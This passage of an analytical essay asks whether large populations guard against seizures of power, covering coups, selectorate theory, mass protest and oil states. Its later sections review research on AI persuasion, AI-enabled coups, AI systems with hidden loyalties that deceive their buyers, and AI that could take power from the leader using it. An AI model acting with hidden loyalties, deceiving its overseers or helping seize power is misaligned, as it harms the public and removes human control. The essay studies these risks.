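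Losing political freedom, unlike losing $2, seriously harms each person however many others lose it too, so the stakes for each person do not shrink as the population grows. But each person can hope that others will take the risks of resisting, and one person's absence matters less in a larger crowd. This fits the evidence that people in larger communities participate less in politics and feel less able to influence it.

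Olson himself described how large groups get round the problem. They can offer benefits to members only, as trade unions and professional associations do, or form federations of small groups in which people notice who is not contributing. In 1988 the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell gave a reply more favourable to large populations. Some collective benefits cost the same however many people enjoy them, and Olson's problem matters less when a few people can provide such a benefit for everyone. For example, a lawsuit that overturns an unlawful decree needs a few people with enough money and determination to bring it, and a larger population is likely to contain more of them.

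The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that large groups can also win by spreading the effort. Someone who has given ten hours to a cause usually finds the eleventh harder than the first. If the burden rises steeply enough, a million people who each give an hour can outdo a small group whose members are exhausted. This argument depends on effort coming from people, because a small group that can buy unlimited effort at a constant price does not face this rising burden.

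These replies show that Olson's argument describes a tendency with many exceptions, but they do not justify Madison's confidence that numbers alone will defeat a minority. A large public also needs organisations, or a few committed individuals with their own resources, and a government bent on capturing power will try to close the organisations and intimidate the individuals.

### Independence when people use the same AI

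Madison dismissed the idea of giving everyone the same opinions because he could not see how anyone would do it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, most commonly to write, edit and come up with ideas. A few companies supply most of these systems. If the systems shifted all their users' opinions in the same direction, they would act like the shared news in the example above, and the benefit of large numbers would disappear.

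AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had British participants discuss policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement with the position they argued for by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

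Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This weakens Condorcet's argument, because if a model makes the same mistake with a million users, few of them are likely to correct it on their own.

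Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich organisations may get the best systems, or the companies that build the systems may decide which positions they will argue for. Equal access would solve only the first problem. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals, which would ease the difficulty that Olson identified.

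These participants had agreed to discuss politics for about 15 minutes in return for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in everyday use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. With some of them, it quietly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot shifted votes by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

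The chatbot rarely found an opening to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never came across the subject. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark may also be too weak. The covert messages about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate.

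Users also became suspicious. They rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Population size does help here, because more users mean more chances that somebody will notice and speak up, but extra users soon add little. If one user in 10,000 would detect and report the manipulation, 50,000 users make a report 99 percent likely.

The experiment is reassuring about one quiet instruction to an ordinary chatbot, but less so about a determined company, which could train a model specifically to persuade, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Their chatbot also argued each person out of whatever view that person already held, so it did not favour either side overall, whereas a company with a cause would push everyone the same way.

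A larger electorate does not dilute an influence that reaches every voter, and in a close contest even a slight influence could matter. Suppose 10,001 independent voters are each equally likely to support either side, and a chatbot raises everyone's chance of supporting one side to 51 percent. By Condorcet's calculation, that side now wins 98 percent of the time, and with more voters its victory is closer to certain. Real elections are less sensitive than this, because most voters have already made up their minds and rival campaigns push back.

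AI systems from different companies may already push opinion in a common direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six leading models, each from a different company. Most discussed a set of policy proposals with models that had not been told to persuade them, while a control group talked about travel. The models' effects on opinion were very similar, with no reliable differences between them. On average, opinions moved in much the same directions as they had in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens hears from competing experts and discusses the issues in small groups. So the common influence may be a good one.

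The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though this was not clearly different from the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same, whereas in the deliberative polls it had narrowed by 0.31 points. People can therefore remain as divided as before while their opinions shift in the same direction, and that shared shift undermines the majority calculation. If Hewitt and colleagues are right that the models have similar effects, having six suppliers adds much less independence than one would expect from six.

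Other research finds more uniformity when people write with AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of a biased model then gave survey answers closer to the model's position. In another, Indian participants who used AI to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans. Essays about food have little bearing on whether people would resist a dictator. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that AI use can change the conclusions scientists draw, which is more worrying because a society relies on its experts to catch each other's mistakes.

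AI can also influence what people say to each other. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral drew like-minded groups away from extreme views and had less effect on mixed groups. That might calm a dangerous faction, but if groups at opposite extremes move toward the same middle, they lose some of the variety Madison relied on.

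*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) treats AI as a filter that alters the messages people exchange, and examines how the direction of its bias affects the opinions a group settles on. Even a small bias can build up. Suppose that each person's opinion is 20 percent their own starting view and 80 percent the average of what they hear from others, and that an AI writing assistant shifts every message by one point on a 100-point scale. People absorb the shift and pass it on in their own messages, which the assistant then shifts again. The average opinion settles four points away from where it would otherwise have been, whether the group has a hundred members or ten billion.

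## Why rulers have needed the cooperation of many people

Public opinion restrains a ruler only if people can act on it. Outside elections, they have done so mainly by refusing to cooperate. No ruler can guard the ministries, collect the taxes and arrest the opposition alone, so soldiers, officials and taxpayers have some power over their government even where they cannot vote. A larger population could strengthen this check if ruling more people requires more helpers, each of whom might refuse.

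### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that a takeover needs k people, that each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing or exposing it, and that one such person is enough to stop it. It succeeds with probability

0.99ᵏ

which is the same formula that gives a plot's chance of staying secret. Ten people would probably succeed and 100 probably would not, while for 1,000 people the chance is about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,000.

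Seizing a capital may take no more soldiers in a large country than in a small one, but staying in power probably takes more helpers. If a government needs one willing official or police officer for every 200 residents, it needs 5,000 of them to run a country of a million people and 500,000 to run a country of 100 million.

One refusal rarely stops a government, though, because a commander can replace a soldier who won't obey. Suppose a force of 1,000 can do its job as long as no more than 5 percent refuse. If each soldier has a 1 percent chance of refusing, about ten will refuse, and the force is practically certain to succeed. If the chance is 10 percent, about 100 will refuse, and the force is practically certain to fail. As in Condorcet's calculation, larger numbers make the likelier outcome more certain. Needing many people is a more reliable protection while a plot is still secret,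 because a single informer can ruin it.

The weakest assumption here is that soldiers decide independently whether to obey, because each soldier considers what the others are likely to do.

### Joining the winning side

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where everyone has a reason to do what they expect others to do. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. He used 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

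For example, take an officer who dislikes the plotters. He values being on the winning side at 10 if the government survives and at only 6 if the coup succeeds. Being on the losing side could mean prison or execution, which he values at −100. If q is his estimate of the coup's chance of success, he does better by joining when

6q − 100(1 − q) > 10(1 − q) − 100q

which is true whenever q is above about 51 percent. An officer with no preference would join at 50 percent. The danger of picking the loser is so great that his political views hardly affect the decision.

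This explains why plotters rush to capture radio stations. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, summarises Singh's advice that plotters should spend little time on the justice of their cause and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, the plotters do win. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often because generals are better placed to create this impression. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who researches the subject, says that even a tenth of an army can prevail. The rest may prefer the old government, but they cannot safely meet to find out that they agree.

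The refusal calculation is therefore far too optimistic for a takeover that has become public. If 10,000 soldiers act on the same broadcast, they may change sides almost as easily as 100 would. The same effect can also save a government. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the senior officers who backed the coup commanded far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting. The plotters cancelled their attack on the parliament because they doubted that anyone would carry it out.

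Singh concluded that ideology matters little during a coup and that civilians rarely affect the result unless they can influence officers. Orbach thinks both claims go too far. Singh's data start in 1950, and seven of his eight detailed cases are from Ghana. Beliefs about who will win depend partly on what people think their colleagues consider right. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler was alive, so once he was known to have survived, claims that the whole army had joined them were no longer credible. In Japan in 1936, some generals sympathised with a coup by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

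Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is even harder to fit into the theory. The plotters captured television stations and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The opposition parties also condemned the coup, so its opponents could rally around the elected government. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites one of Singh's own cases, Ghana in 1967, where plotters successfully spread confusion but still failed because loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

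Civilians can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. Davidson mentions another case in Ghana, where dissatisfaction with a military government was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic one. He adds that the country needed those people to function, which may no longer be true once AI can replace them.

### Are coups less common in larger countries?

If a large population protects governments, countries with more people should have fewer coups. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 possible causes of coups with monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of causes to see which results held up. When they compared each country with itself over time, coups were more likely when its population was smaller. Coups were also more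 likely when population growth was slow. This surprised them because the only earlier study to test growth had found the opposite.

This is some of the most direct evidence in favour of a large population, but it is not strong. Population size did not pass the test when the researchers compared countries in the same region. Most countries' populations grew throughout those sixty years, so population size may partly stand in for the age of a country's institutions or anything else that changed steadily. Gassebner and colleagues say they found correlations and cannot show causes.

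*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect population size to have no effect. In its model, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so adding people without these contributes nothing. This seems roughly right for the first hours of a coup but less convincing for the following months, when the new rulers have to keep the country running.

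### What it costs to keep supporters loyal

Most rulers who stay in power have to keep a group of supporters from defecting to a rival. Selectorate theory is about what rulers must give these supporters to keep them loyal. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by two numbers, the size of its selectorate (S) and the size of its winning coalition (W).

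The number of supporters a ruler needs affects what she spends money on. In one example, a ruler has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. Supporters prefer the public good whenever she needs more than 50 of them. A ruler who depends on many people therefore has a selfish reason to govern well.

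Supporters are more loyal when S, the number of people who could be chosen for the ruling coalition, is large relative to W, the number the ruler needs in it. A challenger needs the help of current supporters to take power, but once in office he can replace them with people he prefers, and he cannot make a binding promise not to. A supporter who defects therefore has only about a W/S chance of keeping a place in the new coalition. If W stays at 100 while S rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, that chance falls from 10 percent to 0.01 percent. Because supporters are then more likely to lose their places if the ruler changes, he can keep their support with smaller rewards.

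This is awkward for the argument that more people make power harder to capture, because here more people make an autocrat safer. But the effect is smaller than the fall from 10 percent to 0.01 percent suggests. Suppose that the ruler provides no public goods and has a budget of $1 billion a year. A challenger can offer 100 supporters the whole budget in his first year, or $10 million each, and will pay the same as the current ruler after that. If supporters value each year's money at a fraction d of the previous year's, the ruler can keep them loyal by spending

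share of the budget = (1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S)

With W = 100 and d = 0.9, this gives:

| Size of selectorate | Defector's chance of a place | Share of budget the ruler must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Increasing the selectorate from 1,000 to 1,000,000 saves the ruler only about 1 percent of the budget, because a defector is already very likely to lose his place when the selectorate is 1,000. An autocrat who already rules a large country would therefore gain almost nothing from a larger population.

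In selectorate theory, population growth enlarges the selectorate only if the new people get a formal part in choosing the ruler. In an autocracy where every adult votes in rigged elections, the selectorate grows with the population, but the winning coalition, the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, may not grow at all. In a democracy where a party needs half the voters, the two grow in proportion. On this theory, a country that wants protection from its rulers should enlarge the winning coalition, which it can do without increasing its population.

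The theory treats all members of the selectorate as interchangeable, but some are much harder to replace than others. A challenger who took power might immediately drop a provincial party official but would hesitate to drop the general whose troops guard the palace. The general therefore has less to fear from defecting than the official does, however large the selectorate is.

### Testing selectorate theory

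The four political scientists who developed the theory tested it in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, and reported that large coalitions went with better government on many measures. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the statistics. The book's tests were supposed to hold the level of democracy constant, but the equations included only the part of democracy that coalition size could not account for. They therefore attributed the effects of everything the two had in common to coalition size.

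When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 28 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and another five reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high. The measures were also crude, with five possible values for W and three for S.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more than other aspects of democracy did. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a finer measure in *A new indicator of coalition size*, and it generally predicted government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type. This answers part of the complaint about measurement.

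This evidence barely tests the awkward result about larger selectorates. In the original data, W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so they were almost statistically indistinguishable. There is reasonable evidence that governments behave better when they depend on more people, but very little evidence about what happens when S grows and W does not.

Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical after the reply. They point out that small ruling elites in China and Vietnam have provided rapid growth and large reductions in poverty, although the theory predicts that such countries should look more like North Korea. They think the theory gives too little weight to who is in the coalition, since some elites want development, and to people outside the selectorate, who may revolt.

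Later evidence on how long regimes last also complicates the theory. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise research on the groups that supported governments around the world from 1789 to 2020. Regimes with larger coalitions lasted longer, whereas selectorate theory predicts that leaders are safest with small ones. Both can be true, because a regime may outlast many leaders. Regimes with more diverse coalitions also lasted longer. An otherwise average regime had about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the next year if one social group supported it, and less than 4 percent if ten or more did. At those rates, about 35 percent of regimes with one supporting group would survive a decade, compared with at least 66 percent of those with ten or more.

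Larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings but did not noticeably reduce the risk of military coups or self-coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on his own power. The findings also hold among autocracies, where a broad coalition may keep a bad government in place for longer.

### Mass armies and the vote

For long periods, rulers needed large numbers of people to fight for them. In a 2014 study of army size in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying so many men. They also found that long-range precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century.

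A government that asks people to risk their lives in a war usually has to offer something in return. It can promise lower taxes or more generous spending, but it might break that promise once the war is over. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued in 2008 that the vote solved this problem because it gave soldiers the power to make the government keep its promises. Von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams?* that most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Governments also needed higher taxes to pay for wars, and citizens asked for the vote in return.

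Needing soldiers gives a ruler a reason to bargain, but coercion and patriotism can sometimes take the place of concessions. In Britain, for example, about two in five men could not vote before the First World War, and in 1918 parliament gave the vote to virtually all men over 21 and to many women over 30. But Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, and from 1849 to 1918 its voting system still gave rich taxpayers far more weight than poor ones. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War without holding a competitive election.

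People's bargaining power depends on the share of them that the army needs. Suppose a ruler wants a million soldiers. If there are two million fit adults, he needs half of them and cannot fill the army if most refuse. If there are 20 million, he needs one in twenty and can pass over anyone who makes demands. In this case, a larger population weakens each person's position, much as a larger selectorate does. The share stays the same only if the country's enemies grow too and it needs a larger army to match theirs.

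### The threat of revolt

People a ruler does not need may still be able to overthrow him. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that this threat drove the expansion of voting rights in nineteenth-century Europe. In their account, elites who feared revolution could not calm the public with temporary benefits, because the public knew these might end when the danger passed. Extending the vote was a more lasting concession. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 electoral reform, reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

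Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He cites research that found little connection between widespread gun ownership and democracy, and notes that Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. This is good evidence against the idea that armed citizens restrain governments, but weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, since an unarmed crowd in the capital may bring down a government.

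A crowd's location seems to matter a great deal. Do and Campante (2008), in *Keeping Dictators Honest*, point out that Paris had about 550,000 inhabitants at the time of the French Revolution, when France had about 29 million. Less than 2 percent of the population could therefore threaten the king directly. In the 1830s, under King Louis-Philippe, silk workers twice captured Lyon, France's second-largest city, and the army put them down. In 1848 a Parisian crowd forced Louis-Philippe to abdicate in less than three days.

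Do and Campante measured how concentrated each country's population was around its capital in 1990 and compared this with ratings of its government from 1996 to 2005. Among autocracies, those with more concentrated populations scored better on five of six measures, including control of corruption and the rule of law. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration went with an improvement of a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. These autocracies also had less inequality after taxes but not before them, which suggests that their governments redistributed more. Democracies showed no such pattern, which fits the theory, since people who can vote a government out have less need to threaten it.

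The researchers allowed for population size, income, ethnic divisions and several other factors, but a comparison between countries cannot rule out every alternative explanation. Their leading example also gives little support to the idea that a large population is a safeguard. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia are both oil-rich autocracies. Kuwait has far fewer people, but most of them live within a few miles of the capital, and the country had much less corruption.

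Rulers can respond to a nearby crowd with repression as well as better government. Autocracies with more people near the capital spent a larger share of their budgets on the military. Rulers can also move the capital away from the crowd. Juscelino Kubitschek, the Brazilian president who built a new inland capital at Brasília, complained that fifty people in the old capital could unsettle fifty million Brazilians.

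A ruler may face the threat of a popular revolt and of a coup by his own allies at the same time, and the two call for opposite responses. According to an extension of selectorate theory that Smith (2022) describes, leaders who mainly fear a revolt enlarge the winning coalition, while those who mainly fear a coup shrink it. Protests can also lead to a coup. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models elites who want to remove a leader but don't know whether others will join them. When a large protest breaks out, they all see at once that the leader is unpopular. The protest then helps to remove the ruler, but may leave generals in power.

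### The 3.5 percent figure

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, examined historical data on campaigns to overthrow governments or end foreign occupations and found that none had failed after at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at the campaign's peak. Activists have often treated 3.5 percent as a target.

The 3.5 percent threshold is a share of the population, so a movement needs 35,000 participants in a country of one million and 10.5 million in a country of 300 million. A larger population gives the opposition more potential members but raises the number it has to recruit by the same proportion. Reaching the same share may be harder in a larger country, since people in larger communities tend to participate less in politics.

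The share of the population that protests might matter partly because soldiers are less willing to shoot at people they know. Suppose each soldier has 100 friends and relatives, and protesters come evenly from all parts of society. If 3.5 percent of the population is protesting, the chance that a soldier knows nobody in the crowd is 0.965 to the power of 100, or about 3 percent. The chance is the same in a country of one million people as in a country of one billion.

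The absolute size of a protest may still matter. Do and Campante quote an observation in *The Economist* about Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 that police could violently disperse 5,000 or even 15,000 people in Kyiv, but that 50,000 were "a different proposition". A very small country could not assemble 50,000 protesters, though it would also have fewer police.

The 3.5 percent figure describes past campaigns and is not a law. Few movements have ever been that large, and most successful ones were smaller. If people join the side they expect to win, as Singh's officers do, a movement may also become very large because the government is already collapsing.

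Chenoweth has also identified two exceptions: the 1962 revolt against the sultan of Brunei, which involved about 4 percent of the population, and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, which involved more than 6 percent. In Brunei, British troops flown in from Singapore defeated the rebels. In Bahrain, the monarchy brought in forces from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to support its own, which already included many foreign recruits. Both rulers had access to armed men with few personal ties to the people they were sent to control.

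## What changes when AI replaces soldiers, officials and taxpayers

The rulers of Brunei and Bahrain survived because foreigners were willing to fight for them. But foreign troops expect pay, and their own governments can call them home. Autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person directing each step, would free a ruler from bargaining with either. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argued that such weapons were already taking over many battlefield roles from soldiers. They worried that governments would start wars more readily if fewer of their own people died in them. The same weapons may also let a ruler use force at home with fewer soldiers.

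### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most detailed analysis of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It was published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy and weapons design, and that can control robots capable of doing a soldier's work.

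A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to him alone, meaning that their developers have trained them to put his instructions above other rules. This need not begin as a plot. In one case Forethought imagines, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the AI systems continue the work.

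It is hard to write a good rule for when military AI systems should obey orders. A system that obeys every order will help with a coup if ordered to, but one that refuses orders it judges unlawful may refuse a valid order in the middle of a war. Generals may not accept that risk, and it gives a head of state who commands the armed forces a legitimate reason to demand obedience.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the ministry or army that bought them while working for someone else. Forethought thinks executives of leading AI companies are the most likely to build in such loyalties, because they control how the systems are made. In 2025 developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Inspection methods will improve along with methods of concealment, but the inspectors may have weaker AI than the company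 they are inspecting. A large population is little help here, because hardly anyone outside the company could examine the system.

Even if no army or ministry used AI, a few people might have sole access to the strongest systems. Rising costs could drive most developers out of the market, or a government could merge the remaining ones for security. Access could also narrow within each company, as executives restrict dangerous systems to fewer employees and AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise use them. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, so this replacement has begun.

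Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of a system with human-level abilities. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will need no more computing power than a human brain to do the same work, which is far from certain. If it is even roughly right, no country could match that workforce by having more children.

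Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and Forethought says that all the scenarios require AI far more capable than that of April 2025, when the analysis appeared. The danger would remain even if the AI did not reliably do what its owners wanted. A leader who seized power with badly controlled AI might hold power for a while and then lose it to the AI, which would be no better for everyone else.

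### When population size stops mattering

A ruler has to consider the people whose cooperation he needs, and AI could make their number very different from the number who live in the country. Suppose, as before, that a government without AI needs one willing official or police officer for every 200 residents. If AI does a share *a* of the work, it needs

helpers = (population / 200) × (1 − a)

| Share of the work done by AI | Helpers needed for 1 million people | Helpers needed for 100 million people |
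|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 500 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 500 |

Under this formula, a large population still protects against a takeover when automation is nearly complete. If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs five people has a 95 percent chance of going undetected, and one that needs 500 has less than a 1 percent chance.

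But the formula assumes that the number of remaining human jobs grows with the population, which is doubtful. A human police officer can watch only so many streets, so a larger country needs more officers. Someone who commands AI systems can give the same order to a thousand copies or a million, so governing more people would take more computers and robots but no more commanders. If ten people control the systems, the ruler needs only those ten, whether the country has a million inhabitants or a billion.

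Large numbers of machines also don't provide the safeguard that large numbers of people do, because copies of one model are not independent. A million soldiers may disagree about an order to fire on a crowd, but a million robots running the same software will probably all fire or all refuse. Their correlation is close to 1, so the effective number of independent people is roughly one. This could benefit the public, since a well-trained model might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts would. But whether the robots refuse would then depend on one model's training and on the few people who decided what it should contain.

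Forethought warns that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they would probably lose their places under a new ruler. If allies can expect to lose their places under the coup leader too, they have less reason to help him take power. This protects the public only if the leader needs human help at the start and the helpers think ahead.

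### A state that depends less on its citizens

People can lose power in this way without anyone planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments have served their citizens fairly well partly because they could not function without them. They suggest that the state's everyday need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers may protect citizens more than elections do, though elections are the more visible safeguard.

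Take taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, report that taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue. They quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from them:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, including AI, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Labour now receives about 60 percent of American national income, so α is about 0.4. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46 percent of GDP. If α rises to 0.9, the maximum drops to about 10 percent, and a government would need other sources of revenue to maintain its spending.

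Irwin and colleagues want AI researchers to study a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. This could replace the lost revenue but not citizens' lost bargaining power, because the government would depend on the AI industry doing well and have less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with paying everyone an income from AI profits. The state would support its citizens instead of relying on their support, which would give it new power over them.

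A government also depends on soldiers and police who have ties to the population and can refuse orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might let the authorities break up a protest before it starts.

The law also depends on people. Police officers, clerks and judges use discretion when they apply a rule, and AI could take over much of this work, along with the drafting of new laws. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the law would become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

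A state that relies on AI instead of human soldiers, officials and taxpayers might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so voters could well welcome each step towards it. Governments would have their own reasons to go ahead, including competition with other countries and the appeal of officials who never build a following of their own. The argument that this shift would make power easier to capture therefore doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions, which makes it more plausible. It is still an argument rather than a measurement, and it may underrate elections. As long as votes count, a voter who pays no tax can help to remove a government just as well as one who does.

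von Knebel reviewed research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and then considered what automation would do to each cause.

| Support for democracy | Why it may have helped | What automation may change |
|---|---|---|
| Mass armies | Rulers offered rights in return for military service | Drones reduce the need for soldiers |
| Educated workers | Industry needed skilled people, who could bargain | AI does more of the skilled work |
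| Falling inequality | The rich had less to fear from poorer voters | Owners of AI may pull further ahead |
| Innovation | Open societies may invent more | AI may invent for any government |
| Success in war | Democracies had motivated troops and chose their wars carefully | Machines need no motivation |
| Use of information | Central planners could not process enough of it | AI can process far more |

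Only the first two have much to do with needing large numbers of people. Some of the others are also uncertain. For example, one study of 132 countries found autocracies were less innovative, but other studies found no such link.

Von Knebel considers the advantage in handling information the most likely to disappear, because the Soviet planners' difficulties were partly computational. This seems too quick, since officials in a dictatorship also have reasons to send their superiors false figures, and a faster computer would not correct them. Surveillance that bypasses the officials might give their superiors accurate information.

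He also mentions that some researchers expect autonomous weapons to become widely available outside governments within two decades. This could work in the other direction, because a ruler would again have to fear his people, and a larger population would contain more people able to threaten him. It would also contain more terrorists with access to the same weapons.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil-rich states offer a way to check part of this argument, because some of their governments have already been able to fund themselves without taxing their citizens' work. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares these states to ones that would get their revenue from AI. A government has less reason to build schools if its revenue comes from oil rather than from its people's earnings, and the same could be true if it comes from AI.

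Oil-rich autocracies seem to last longer. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with high oil and gas income per person had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

Haber and Menaldo made the best-known challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil states differ from other countries in many ways that have nothing to do with oil, so a fair test should follow each country over time. Using data going back as far as 1800, they found that greater reliance on natural resources was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many versions of the test it was associated with less.

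Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the years since 1800 contain no useful information, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate, or five times their rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person are counted as producers.

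Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. The timing fits the theory well, since oil money should free a government from relying on taxpayers only when the government receives it. But most of the richest oil states that never became democratic are in the Middle East and North Africa, so something else about those regions may account for part of the difference.

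It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from taxes. In a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, people monitored officials more closely when the treatment concerned taxation, but not when it concerned a windfall. Surveys in fifteen African countries likewise linked resource income to weaker tax enforcement and less demand for democracy. But Ross calls the cross-country evidence somewhat fragile, and oil could also keep autocrats in power by paying for repression or attracting foreign backers. If repression is the main cause, AI might have a similar effect even in a country where everybody still paid taxes.

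Norway is the usual counterexample. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, lists it with Botswana among the countries that have benefited economically from their natural wealth. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Masi et al. (2024) found more generally that income from resources such as oil and minerals weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, but not where political institutions limited the power of the executive.

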